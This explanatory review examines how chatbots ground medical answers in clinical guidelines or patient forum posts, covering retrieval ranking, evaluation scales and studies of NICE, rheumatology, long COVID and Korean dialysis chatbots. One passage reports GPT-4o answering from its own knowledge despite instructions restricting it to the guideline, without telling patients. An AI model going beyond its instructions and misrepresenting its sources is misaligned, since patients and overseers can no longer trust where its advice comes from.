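# Grounding medical chatbots in clinical guidelines and patient forum posts: accuracy, relevance and safety

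## How a chatbot answers from guidelines or patient posts

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in conversation. Most such chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text how to compose text of its own, and some of them look up documents before they answer. The documents may be clinical guidelines, which professional or public bodies issue after reviewing the evidence, or posts in which patients and carers describe what happened to them. Someone who types "How do I prepare for a colonoscopy, and what does it feel like?" has a use for both. (A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.)

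The first half of that question is medical. A doctor can see the bowel wall properly only if the bowel is empty, so guidelines on preparation give details on diet and laxatives, including how to split the laxative between the evening before and the day of the procedure. They also cover people who need different instructions, such as those who take insulin or blood thinners. Guidelines are not much help with the second half. Patients who have had the procedure can describe how the drink tastes, whether chilling it made it easier to get down, how the night went and how much they remember after the sedative. But each patient followed one hospital's instructions, perhaps years ago, and readers can't easily tell which parts of the story would hold for anyone else.

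People do look for such stories. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 76% of adults who use social media for health information said one reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences, and 36% called it a major reason. People also commonly ask chatbots about health. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. That is the company's own count, and it covers everything from lab results to advice on a healthier routine.

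Some online health advice is neither a guideline nor a patient's story. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides online health communities into doctor-led and peer-led ones. Licensed professionals write or check the content in doctor-led communities, such as WebMD or the Chinese site Dingxiang Doctor. In peer-led communities, such as Reddit forums, lay people share experiences and support each other. The 56 people surveyed, nearly all students in China, generally found doctor-led communities reliable but hard to understand. Peer-led communities gave them concrete examples, but also a good deal of misleading content and advertising. A doctor's reply on a doctor-led site is not a guideline, since it may rest on that doctor's judgement of one case with no review of the evidence.

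### From documents to an answer

The usual way to connect a chatbot to any of these sources is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program fetches passages from a collection of documents, the corpus, and the language model writes its answer from them. Basing an answer on retrieved documents, instead of only on what the model learned in training, is called grounding. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025), a review of 23 articles on chatbots of this type, describes three steps: index the documents, retrieve what is relevant to the question, and generate an answer from it. These steps involve several decisions, most of which can change what the patient reads.

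Before users ask any questions, the program splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. A forum post is usually short enough to stay whole, but a guideline may run to a hundred pages, and splitting it can put a rule about a laxative in one passage and the exception for people with kidney disease in the next. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap to reduce this problem, but a rule and an exception three pages apart will still end up in separate passages.

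An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its developers trained it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For example, the vectors for "bowel preparation" and "the stuff you drink the night before" should be close together even though the phrases share no words. The program stores the vectors in an index.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program compares it with every vector in the index. The common measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d it is

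(q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q · d means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only direction counts.

The program ranks the passages by score and copies the top few into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt also includes the patient's question and, usually, instructions to answer from the passages, cite them, and indicate when they do not contain the answer. The model's answer can still mix information from the passages with older knowledge from its training, which may correct or contradict them.

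### Why the post comes first

An invented example with very small vectors shows what the ranking step does. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for how far a text concerns the experience of a colonoscopy and one for how far it concerns the preparation. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely has a meaning that anybody could name.) The colonoscopy question is (3, 4). A patient post is (4, 3), since its writer says something about the laxative but more about the day itself. A guideline passage on laxatives is (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5, so each similarity is the sum of products divided by 25:

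- patient post: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96
- guideline passage: (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / 25 = 20/25 = 0.80

The post ranks first because it covers both subjects in the question, while the guideline passage covers only one. This happens even though the question is more about preparation. The score does not measure authority. If the writer had advised skipping the morning half of the laxative, which can leave the bowel too dirty to examine, the post would still score 0.96, because it would cover the same two subjects in the same proportions.

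The problem is worse when posts far outnumber guideline passages. A forum may hold hundreds of posts about colonoscopies, while a guideline has one passage on the laxative. If the prompt has room for five passages and a few dozen posts score around 0.9, posts fill all five places and the language model never receives the guideline. A better language model only partly solves this. It may recognise that a post is an anecdote, and many recent chatbots can search again if the first search finds too little, but the model cannot cite a passage that no search has retrieved.

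Most medical systems avoid this problem because their sources are vetted for authority before the search begins. Guan and colleagues describe RAG in healthcare as drawing on curated, authoritative material such as guidelines, textbooks and medical records. Ranking passages by subject alone does little damage when every source is reputable, but adding patient posts to the corpus removes that protection.

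A developer could add authority to the score by hand. Multiplying every guideline score by 1.25 raises the passage above from 0.80 to 1.00, ahead of the post. But the same factor also applies to questions that a post answers better. Suppose a patient asks only what the drink tastes like, and a post describing the taste scores 0.90 while a guideline passage on doses scores 0.75. The factor raises the guideline passage to about 0.94, so it outranks the post and the patient gets the dosing schedule instead of a description of the taste.

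It is also unclear how a program would recognise authority. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 100 common health questions in January 2026, requested sources, and examined the 615 it returned. About three quarters (75.7%) came from established institutions, a category in which the researchers included Wikipedia and news outlets as well as hospitals and government agencies. About 65% of the pages named no author, and 70% had no statement of medical review. Medical institutions listed references on only 13% of their pages, while the encyclopedia pages always had them, so a program that favoured pages with references would tend to rank an encyclopedia above a hospital. The publisher's identity is probably a better guide to authority than anything on the page, but developers have to attach it to each document because similarity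 scores do not measure it.

### Three ways to combine the sources

Another possible solution is for the program to split the question in two and search for each half separately.

| Passage | Whole question (3, 4) | Preparation only (0, 4) | Experience only (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient post (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guideline passage (0, 5) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the question split, the guideline passage and the post each rank first for the part they should answer. Real questions are harder to split, and even after a split, a post entirely about laxatives could outrank the guideline on the preparation half. To prevent this, the developer has to decide which source may answer which kind of question.

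With pooled sources there is no such decision. Guidelines and posts are stored in one corpus and ranked together, and the model can use both in the same answer. The dose may come from a gastroenterology society and the tip about timing from a forum post, but the patient can't tell them apart unless the answer has careful citations. The answer then depends on how the passages are ranked and how the model uses them.

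A developer can keep the sources separate, using professional documents for the answer and showing a patient post apart from it as an example of one person's experience. Yuan and colleagues' colorectal cancer chatbot, CanAnswer, works this way. Patient posts cannot displace professional material from the answer, however many there are, because the two are never ranked together. But a vivid account of somebody who skipped the morning dose and came to no harm may stay with a reader longer than the correct instruction just above it.

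A chatbot can pair its sources, showing professional evidence and patient posts side by side under the same claim, each with a label. Evidotes, for example, sets research papers beside patient posts. Under the claim that the morning dose of bowel prep matters, a reader might find a trial in one column and, in the other, a post from a patient who skipped the dose and needed a second colonoscopy, or from one who skipped it and did not. Readers can see disagreements that a pooled answer would hide, but they have to weigh the evidence themselves, which many people use a chatbot to avoid.

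### What makes an answer good

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks what to do about it before a colonoscopy. The top passage the chatbot retrieves is a forum post whose writer stopped the drug a week ahead without any trouble and advises doing the same. The chatbot tells the patient to stop the blood thinner a week before the procedure.

That answer is faithful, because it matches its retrieved source, and relevant, because it fits the question and the situation of the person who asked. But it is inaccurate, because it does not agree with current medical knowledge. Some of these drugs need a pause of only a day or two, and some patients should not stop at all. It is also unsafe, because a patient with a mechanical heart valve who follows it could have a stroke. The model did what its instructions required, and the error came from the source. The choice of source therefore remains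 just as important as models improve, because a model that follows its retrieved passages more closely will also repeat more of their mistakes, unless it gets better at noticing them.

The opposite failure is an answer that is accurate but unfaithful to its source. The model gives correct advice from what it learned in training, but cites a passage that does not contain it. The patient comes to no harm, but nobody can use the citation to check the advice. This has been common. Jacques and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, in which between 50% and 90% of health answers from language models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the share may well be different today.

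Safety is also different from accuracy. "Drink the second half of the laxative on the morning of the procedure" is correct for most people, but it doesn't warn that the wrong laxative could hurt a patient with kidney disease. An inaccurate answer can also be harmless, as when a chatbot gets the length of the tube wrong.

Researchers usually measure these qualities by asking clinicians to score each answer on each one, often from 1 to 5, ideally with a written description of what every number means. On a safety rating, 1 might mean likely serious harm and 5 no foreseeable harm. Some researchers reverse the scale, so a high score is hard to interpret without reading the descriptions. Good practice is to have several reviewers score independently, without knowing which system wrote which answer, and to report how far they agreed.

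Clinicians can judge accuracy and safety from their own knowledge. To judge faithfulness, they also need to see the retrieved passages. Doctors are perhaps not the best judges of whether a description of the experience is useful to a nervous patient.

The lowest safety scores, and how many of them there are, matter more than the mean. For example, a chatbot might score 5 on nineteen answers and 1 on a twentieth that told a patient to stop a blood thinner. Its mean would be 4.8, so it would look clearly safer than a chatbot that scored 4 on every answer.

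Some developers use rubrics instead of a general scale. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who devise realistic health scenarios and write down what a strong response to each should do. A rubric for the blood thinner question might include telling the patient to speak to the prescriber before stopping anything, and an answer without that advice would lose the mark for it. The method can catch only omissions the physicians anticipated. Guan and colleagues note that the field lacks standardised evaluation frameworks, so a score of 4.5 may not mean the same thing from two different groups of reviewers.

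## Chatbots that answer from clinical guidelines alone

Leaving forum posts out of the corpus is the surest way to keep them from outranking guidelines. Several research groups have built chatbots this way. Their results give a baseline for anyone considering adding patient posts, because they show how good guideline-only answers are and what patients still don't get from them.

### Searching 300 NICE guidelines

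The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the UK's main clinical guidelines, which are too long to search easily during an appointment. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from 300 of these guidelines, which average 9,611 words each.

Their program splits each guideline at its headings, so a recommendation stays with the text around it. It cuts sections longer than 600 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one) at a sub-heading or paragraph break, overlapping the pieces by 50 tokens, and merges pieces shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 passages.

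The program then searches in two ways at once. It compares vectors, as in the colonoscopy example, and it also runs BM25, a formula that scores a passage by how often it contains the words in the question, with more weight on rare words. Keyword search misses paraphrases but is good at exact terms such as drug names. To merge the two ranked lists, the program gives each passage the score

w₁ / (k + r₁) + w₂ / (k + r₂)

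where r₁ and r₂ are the passage's ranks in the two lists, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two searches, and k is a constant that limits how much a top rank counts. With k = 60 and both weights at 1, a passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031. It beats a passage that comes first in one list and fiftieth in the other (1/61 + 1/110, or 0.025).

Finally, another model, the reranker, processes the question together with each of the top 15 passages and reorders them. This is more precise than comparing two vectors that the embedding model computed separately, but running it on all 10,195 passages would take too much computation.

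| Search method | Right passage first | Right passage in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Best embedding model | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

With keywords added, the embedding search ranked the right passage first slightly less often, but the reranker more than made up for this. However, the 7,901 test questions were easy in that a language model wrote each one from a passage in the corpus, so every question had a passage that answered it and probably shared some of its wording.

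To test the chatbot, the researchers wrote 70 questions with reference answers from the guidelines. For each question, the chatbot received the top ten passages, with instructions to use only those passages and to say so if none were relevant. Another language model checked whether each claim in the answer followed from the passages. On this measure of faithfulness, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with the passages and 34.8% without them.

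That comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, since a model can't be expected to stick to passages it wasn't given. A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 88.3% when it could search NICE's own website and 99.1% when it was given the retrieved passages.

Seven NHS clinicians also scored the answers from two models that had the passages. GPT-4.1 earned 69.1 points out of 70 for accuracy and o4-mini earned 67.6, and the clinicians found no answer entirely wrong. On average, however, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers and three of o4-mini's as unsafe, mostly because the answers left out something important, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening.

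A faithfulness score can't detect omissions, because the source may still support every sentence that remains. o4-mini had the highest faithfulness score of all the models tested but gave three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1. The clinicians rated no answers from models without retrieval, so their ratings can't be used to measure how much the guidelines added.

### Harder questions and a larger corpus

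Retrieval looks much worse in Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 from practice material for US medical licensing exams. They used expert answers to list 1,924 facts that adequate answers would need. Nine medical students checked the top 16 passages for each question against those facts, and nine residents and clinical fellows checked the answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Altogether they made 80,482 judgements.

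A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the necessary facts. Only 21.8% of passages did. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The results were better for patients' questions than for exam questions, but a quarter of the patients' questions still had no relevant passage.

Even when the search found something useful, the models often ignored it. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages they did cite were irrelevant. (A model can use a passage without citing it, so these figures are only an indirect measure of use.)

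Part of the problem was the corpus. Guidelines made up little more than 1% of it, and the rest included 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main database of medical research, and 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this in its answer. A corpus containing only guidelines would have prevented that error, but it would not solve the underlying problem that a passage can be on the same subject as the question and still lack the fact the patient needs.

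Bad passages also made the answers worse than no passages. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it. The models tended to leave out facts that the passages did not contain, including some they had given correctly without retrieval. Llama covered 46.7% of the facts missing from the passages when it answered without retrieval, but only 39.4% with retrieval.

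The problem persisted with a stronger model, GPT-5.4 (2026), which lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on medical question sets and 5.0 points on published clinical cases when it was given retrieved passages in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. This recovered most of the loss, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had without retrieval. They suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in textbooks and journals, so good passages add little while bad ones can still cause errors. If so, retrieval should help most with material that a model can't have learned, such as a newly revised guideline or a hospital's own protocol.

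### The same model with and without the guideline

A model's own knowledge may also be too limited for guidelines on narrow specialties. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested this with the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth. They wrote 50 questions on it, from risk factors to rehabilitation, and asked six chatbots each question three times. Three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery rated all 900 answers from 1 to 5.

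The chatbot with the guideline ran on GPT-5 and averaged 3.80 for accuracy. Four models without the guideline, none of which ran on GPT-5, averaged between 2.54 and 2.86. The sixth chatbot also ran on GPT-5, but searched the research literature instead of the guideline. It scored 3.50, which was not significantly lower than 3.80. Much of the guideline chatbot's lead over the four models may therefore have come from GPT-5 rather than the guideline.

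In their second experiment, the researchers removed this problem by asking each of five models the same questions with and without passages from the guideline. Each model was compared with itself, so its general knowledge and writing ability cannot explain the difference. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradict established knowledge.

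| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Answers with hallucinations, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36%, 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26%, 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28%, 4% |

The weaker models gained most in accuracy. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, though both already scored above 4 on a scale that ends at 5, which left little room to improve. Hallucinations fell sharply in all five models. The guideline added an average of 1.11 points on 25 new questions, compared with 0.64 on the original set.

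Vollmer and colleagues used an automated judge because they could not hide from the experts which answers came from the guideline. They deleted the citations from every answer, but the experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Experts who expect the guideline to help may unintentionally give those answers higher scores. The judge was not told which answers were which, and its scores were close to the experts'. However, if the experts were biased, a judge with similar scores may share their bias. The judge did not simply favor longer answers, since those with the guideline averaged 264 words and those without it 484.

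How much hallucinations fell is also uncertain. The experts flagged 1.3% of Mistral's answers in the first round, while the judge flagged 36% in the second. Graders with similar definitions can evidently apply them very differently. The evidence that hallucinations fell is stronger, because the fall appeared in every model and again on the new questions.

The results depended heavily on the search. When the researchers skipped it and gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline directly, accuracy rose from 4.08 to 4.96 and hallucinations disappeared. With the ordinary search, accuracy rose only to 4.44, less than half of that improvement.

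### What rheumatology patients asked

The questions about NICE guidelines and oral cancer all came from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers, but patients ask about whatever worries them. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten GPT-4o chatbots released for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany, each restricted to the current German guideline for one disease. Rheumatologists at 13 centres handed out leaflets with a link to the chatbots, which patient organisations also advertised. Users asked 6,291 questions from September 2025 to January 2026.

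Half of the questions were about the disease itself, and more than a third were about medication and monitoring. Others were about diagnosis, exercise and daily life, or prognosis. One user had been taking a new medicine for a week and a half, felt better but still not well, and wanted to know when it would start working properly. Another asked whether strength or endurance training was better for the back.

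Users rated 42.5% of the answers and liked 92.9% of those. The most common complaint about the 190 disliked answers was that they were insufficient (125 cases). In an optional survey with 602 responses, 84.1% found the answers easy to understand and 67.3% found them trustworthy. People who try a chatbot they found through a leaflet and then fill in a survey about it probably like chatbots more than the average patient does. Wilhelmi and colleagues did not measure whether patients knew more or managed their disease better afterwards. That requires a controlled trial, such as *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, which studied Korean kidney patients.

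Safety was harder to assess because there were too many answers (6,291) for two rheumatologists to read. They rated a random sample of 100 on several scales, including safety. The researchers used these ratings to adjust the instructions for a language model, which then rated all the answers. It gave 95.3% the top safety mark and classed 11 (0.2%) as potentially unsafe. The rheumatologists reviewed those 11 and agreed that one was potentially unsafe, because it wrongly described injecting cortisone under the skin during flares.

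This is weak evidence that the other 6,280 answers were safe. If one answer in 200 were dangerous, a random sample of 100 would contain no dangerous answers about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100), so the researchers could easily have calibrated their model without a dangerous example. The model's other ratings are also hard to reconcile with its 11 warnings. It marked 6.0% of answers (over 370) as incorrect, a grade reserved for major errors with potential for harm. The rheumatologists did not review these answers as a group.

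*A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on 46 questions about shingles without supplying any guideline. Five dermatologists read every answer, and at least three of them judged 28.7% of the answers potentially unsafe. The gap between this rate and the 0.2% for the rheumatology answers doesn't show how much guidelines reduce the danger, because the shingles study used a stricter method. The dermatologists chose questions partly for their importance to safety, and they counted a serious omission as unsafe. If they had read the rheumatology answers in the same way, they would probably have found more than one problem.

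The rheumatology chatbots were also limited by gaps in their guidelines. They declined to answer 263 questions, and a rheumatologist found that the guidelines contained answers to only 45 of them. A better search could not have helped with the other 218.

At other times GPT-4o filled gaps from its own knowledge, although its instructions forbade this. Some of those answers were clinically sound, but a patient who has been told that the chatbot uses only the guideline has no reason to suspect that part of an answer came from elsewhere. In the automated rating, only 45.0% of answers were fully in line with the retrieved guideline passages, though these ratings agreed poorly with a rheumatologist's.

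### When the guideline is thin

For a new disease, the gaps may be larger than the guideline. Long COVID has more than 200 reported symptoms and no agreed test, and much of the official guidance on it rests on expert consensus. The developers of *Guide-RAG* (DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out what to add. They had GPT-4o answer 20 questions, written by a doctor who specialises in long COVID, in six ways:

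- with no documents
- with one US guideline
- with the guideline and three systematic reviews, which are articles that collect and assess the research on a question
- with 110 of the studies that the guideline cites
- with all of PubMed
- with a web search limited to peer-reviewed publications

GPT-4o also compared the answers in pairs. Answers based on the guideline and three reviews did best overall, winning between 57.5% and 65% of comparisons with those based on the guideline alone, the cited studies or PubMed. Although they drew on only four documents, GPT-4o judged them more comprehensive than answers from the two larger collections. It judged answers from PubMed slightly more relevant.

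These margins are small. With 20 questions, 65% means 13 wins, and a fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 20 flips about 13% of the time. The model that wrote the answers was also the only judge, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ratings.

The example is more persuasive than the percentages. They asked how to manage problems with the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and blood pressure. The answer based on PubMed recommended exercise training, citing a review that based the idea on other diseases. Long COVID specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make patients worse. The answer based on the guideline and reviews recommended a personalised programme that starts with exercises lying down or on a recumbent bike. The bad advice came from a published review article, so accepting only sources from medical journals would not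 have kept it out.

Small, well-chosen collections therefore seem sensible for poorly understood diseases, but somebody has to choose the documents and replace them as the evidence changes.

### Old versions and local rules

Well-established guidelines go out of date too. One of the rheumatology chatbots told users that no drugs in the JAK inhibitor class had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis of the spine. That was true when the guideline came out, but regulators had since approved some, and one user wrote in to name two. The chatbot had found the right passage and reported it accurately. The oral cancer guideline, from March 2021, was over four years old when Vollmer and colleagues began their tests. They also used it as the answer key, so a model could lose marks for giving newer information.

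One of the main advantages of retrieval is that a developer can swap in a new guideline without retraining the model. But the model may still miss some of the changes. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the new guideline, then asked for current advice.

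The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, detected a change in 98.0% of cases, but its advice included the whole change in only 77.9%. That standard is demanding, and 91.6% of the model's answers were still clinically correct. Common errors in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included dropping an important condition and applying the new advice to the wrong group of patients. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the new text reduced the share of answers with outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly raise the share that included the whole change.

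Zeng and colleagues gave the models both versions, so deleting the old guideline from the corpus might prevent some of these errors, but it would not remove anything the model learned in training.

Current guidance can also be wrong for a particular patient, because hospitals give different advice. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, had a chatbot answer real questions from transplant patients using the handbooks of several institutions, one at a time. The answers sometimes differed between handbooks, and the researchers found more disagreements as their search improved. Ranking sources by authority would not resolve these disagreements, since every handbook comes from a reputable institution. The chatbot would have to know which hospital is treating the patient.

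### Difficult language and missing experience

Guideline authors write for clinicians, so a chatbot that stays close to their text may be hard for patients to follow. US health bodies recommend writing for patients at a sixth-grade reading level, around age 11 or 12. *Reliability and readability of five AI chatbots for concussion health advice* compared chatbots that retrieve documents with others that rely on their training, and none wrote simply enough to meet that level.

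Human authors also rarely meet the sixth-grade reading standard. *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication*, a meta-analysis, cites an earlier study in which only 2.1% of 2,585 patient education texts from leading medical journals met it. The formulas behind these figures mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so the word "colonoscopy" raises a text's grade level even for readers who know it well.

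Raters disagreed about how readable the rheumatology answers were. The chatbots had instructions to use plain language, but the language model that rated their answers judged only 21.9% fully ready for patients. The two rheumatologists gave that mark to 93% and 86% of their sample. Poor readability is probably the easiest weakness of guideline chatbots to fix with a better model or prompt. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for sixth-grade language made answers easier to read without necessarily lowering their quality.

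But plainer wording cannot add information that the guideline never covered. The patient who was a week and a half into a new medicine could learn from a guideline how long it usually takes to work, but little about how other people got through the wait or told a slow start from a drug that wasn't working. One survey respondent called the answers "very dry" and found ChatGPT's voice mode less professional but more empathetic.

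Researchers who write their test questions from a guideline will miss this gap, because recommendations don't prompt questions about how a laxative tastes or what the third week on a new drug is like. Wilhelmi and colleagues propose expanding the corpus with other verified information for patients. That might explain the drug better, but most of it would still come from people who have never taken it.

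## Korean dialysis patients: forum answers rated by clinicians, and a guideline chatbot on trial

A Korean team took the test questions for *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, published in November 2026, from a patient forum instead of a guideline. Clinicians first rated answers from the forum and from four language models. Dialysis patients then tried guideline chatbots for four weeks. Dialysis only partly replaces kidney function, and potassium and phosphorus from food build up in the blood between sessions, so patients have to watch what they eat and drink.

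### What patients ask on KidneyCafe

The forum, KidneyCafe, is a large South Korean community for kidney patients and their carers. Members of the same team had already used software to sort 124,211 of its posts, from 2003 to 2024, into six topics according to which words tended to occur together (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing Social Media Data to Understand Information Needs About Kidney Diseases*). Family health and support was the largest topic (28%), followed by medication and side effects (21%) and tests and diagnosis (20%). Another 12% (14,495 posts) were about managing the disease from day to day, and in 4,276 of these, people asked whether a particular food was safe. One person asked whether curry is high in potassium, and another asked about wild mango jelly.

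Developers can use such questions to decide what to put in a corpus. A guideline may cover when to restrict potassium, but it is unlikely to give the potassium content of curry, so a chatbot for these patients also needs data on foods.

The researchers chose 60 KidneyCafe questions with high view counts for the clinicians to rate, 20 each on tests, medicines and supplements, and diet. High view counts suggest that many patients share a worry, but choosing questions this way tends to miss rare and complicated cases, where bad advice may do the most damage. The selection also left out the forum's largest topic. A patient whose sister has just offered a kidney may learn more from people who have been in the same position than from a pharmacist or a language model. The clinicians therefore judged the forum mainly on subjects where professional knowledge matters most.

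### How clinicians rated the answers

In October 2024, the researchers put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver. They asked each question three times in separate chats and kept the answer closest in meaning to the other two, so that the clinicians would rate a typical one. They also included real replies from KidneyCafe.

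Five nephrologists (kidney specialists) rated the answers about tests, five pharmacists rated those about medicines, and five dietitians rated those about food. They scored accuracy and safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

The forum's replies averaged 2.49 for accuracy and 2.44 for safety. GPT-4o averaged 3.60 and 3.67, and Gemini averaged 3.54 and 3.62, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude averaged 3.32 and 3.45, and CLOVA X, the weakest model, still averaged 3.08 for accuracy. The forum's scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and a forum reply one standard deviation above the forum's average would score 3.70 for accuracy, slightly above GPT-4o's average.

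Some of the gap probably comes from the rating scales. Full marks for accuracy required a comprehensive explanation, and full marks for safety required emphasis on suitable precautions. Suppose a patient asks whether barley tea is all right, and another replies, "Yes, I drink it, but count it towards your fluids." Even if that is correct and all the first patient needed, it could lose marks on both scales because it doesn't explain anything about phosphorus or mention checking with a dietitian. Chatbots tend to write several paragraphs and add warnings.

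The researchers did not match the forum replies to the models' answers for length, context or style, so a higher score could reflect better knowledge or just a more thorough answer. They hid the models' identities and shuffled the answers, but a clinician could probably still recognise a patient's reply easily. The experts on oral cancer nearly always knew which answers came from the guideline, even though the differences there were subtler.

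The comparison also can't show whether guidelines make a better corpus than forum posts, because all four models answered from what they had learned in training and retrieved no documents. The forum's score doesn't predict how well a chatbot grounded in forum posts would do, either. Such a chatbot could combine several replies and leave out bad advice, which might raise its score, or it could repeat an error in more convincing prose. In a direct test, one model would answer the same questions twice, once from guideline passages and once from forum posts, and clinicians would rate both sets of answers without knowing their source.

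Newer versions have replaced all four models, so the models' scores are out of date. The forum's score depends instead on which replies the clinicians saw and what they expected of a good answer.

### What the agreement figure means

The researchers described agreement among the clinicians as strong, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.802 and 0.984, where 1 is the maximum. But as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, alpha reflects whether raters put items in a similar order, not whether they give them the same scores. For example, if one dietitian gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 for safety and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, alpha is 1, even though the first dietitian considers one of the answers dangerous and the second gives it a middling score.

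Alpha also describes how reliable the average of all the ratings is, so it rises with the number of raters. If every rater's scores are equally spread out, then

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With five raters, an alpha of 0.802 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.45, and 0.984 corresponds to about 0.92. Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.45 would reach an alpha of 0.94 without agreeing any better.

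The mix of answers also affects alpha. If clinicians all score forum replies well below chatbot answers, alpha can be high even when they disagree about which chatbot is safest. Agreement was much lower in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, where the raters compared only models. The reliability of their patient safety scores was 0.246 for a single rater and 0.494 for the average of three. Unlike alpha, that measure also falls when raters use different parts of the scale, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

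The high alphas are therefore good evidence that the clinicians ranked the answers in a similar order, but weaker evidence that a reply scoring 2.44 is unsafe in absolute terms. They also can't show whether the three professions were equally strict. All four models scored lowest on diet, which could mean that their answers on diet were worse or that the dietitians rated more strictly.

### Why estimates of forum accuracy differ

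An average of 2.49 out of 5 looks hard to reconcile with some earlier research. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list*, checked 4,600 messages from an unmoderated mailing list and found only 10 false or misleading. Other members corrected seven, on average within about four and a half hours.

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, also reached a fairly favourable conclusion. They asked 17 people, eight of them doctors, to rate 25 discussions about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit, Mumsnet and the health site Patient. In 11 of 79 assessments the raters judged the information inaccurate, and in three they warned that somebody might act on it in a way that put their health at risk. The doctors' accuracy ratings averaged 2.6 on a scale where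 1 was best. Reversed to match the Korean scale, that is about 3.4, much closer to GPT-4o's 3.60 than to KidneyCafe's 2.49.

Other researchers found more to worry about. *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* (Høj, Thomsen and colleagues, 2025) covered comments on asthma, hay fever and eczema. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* (Kamiński, Borger and colleagues, 2020) examined replies on a Polish forum about digestive problems. *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* (Knoepke, Slack and colleagues, 2018) assessed advice between people with implanted defibrillators, devices that shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compared advice on two parenting sites with medical reference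 works.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | All 4,600 messages | 0.2% false or misleading |
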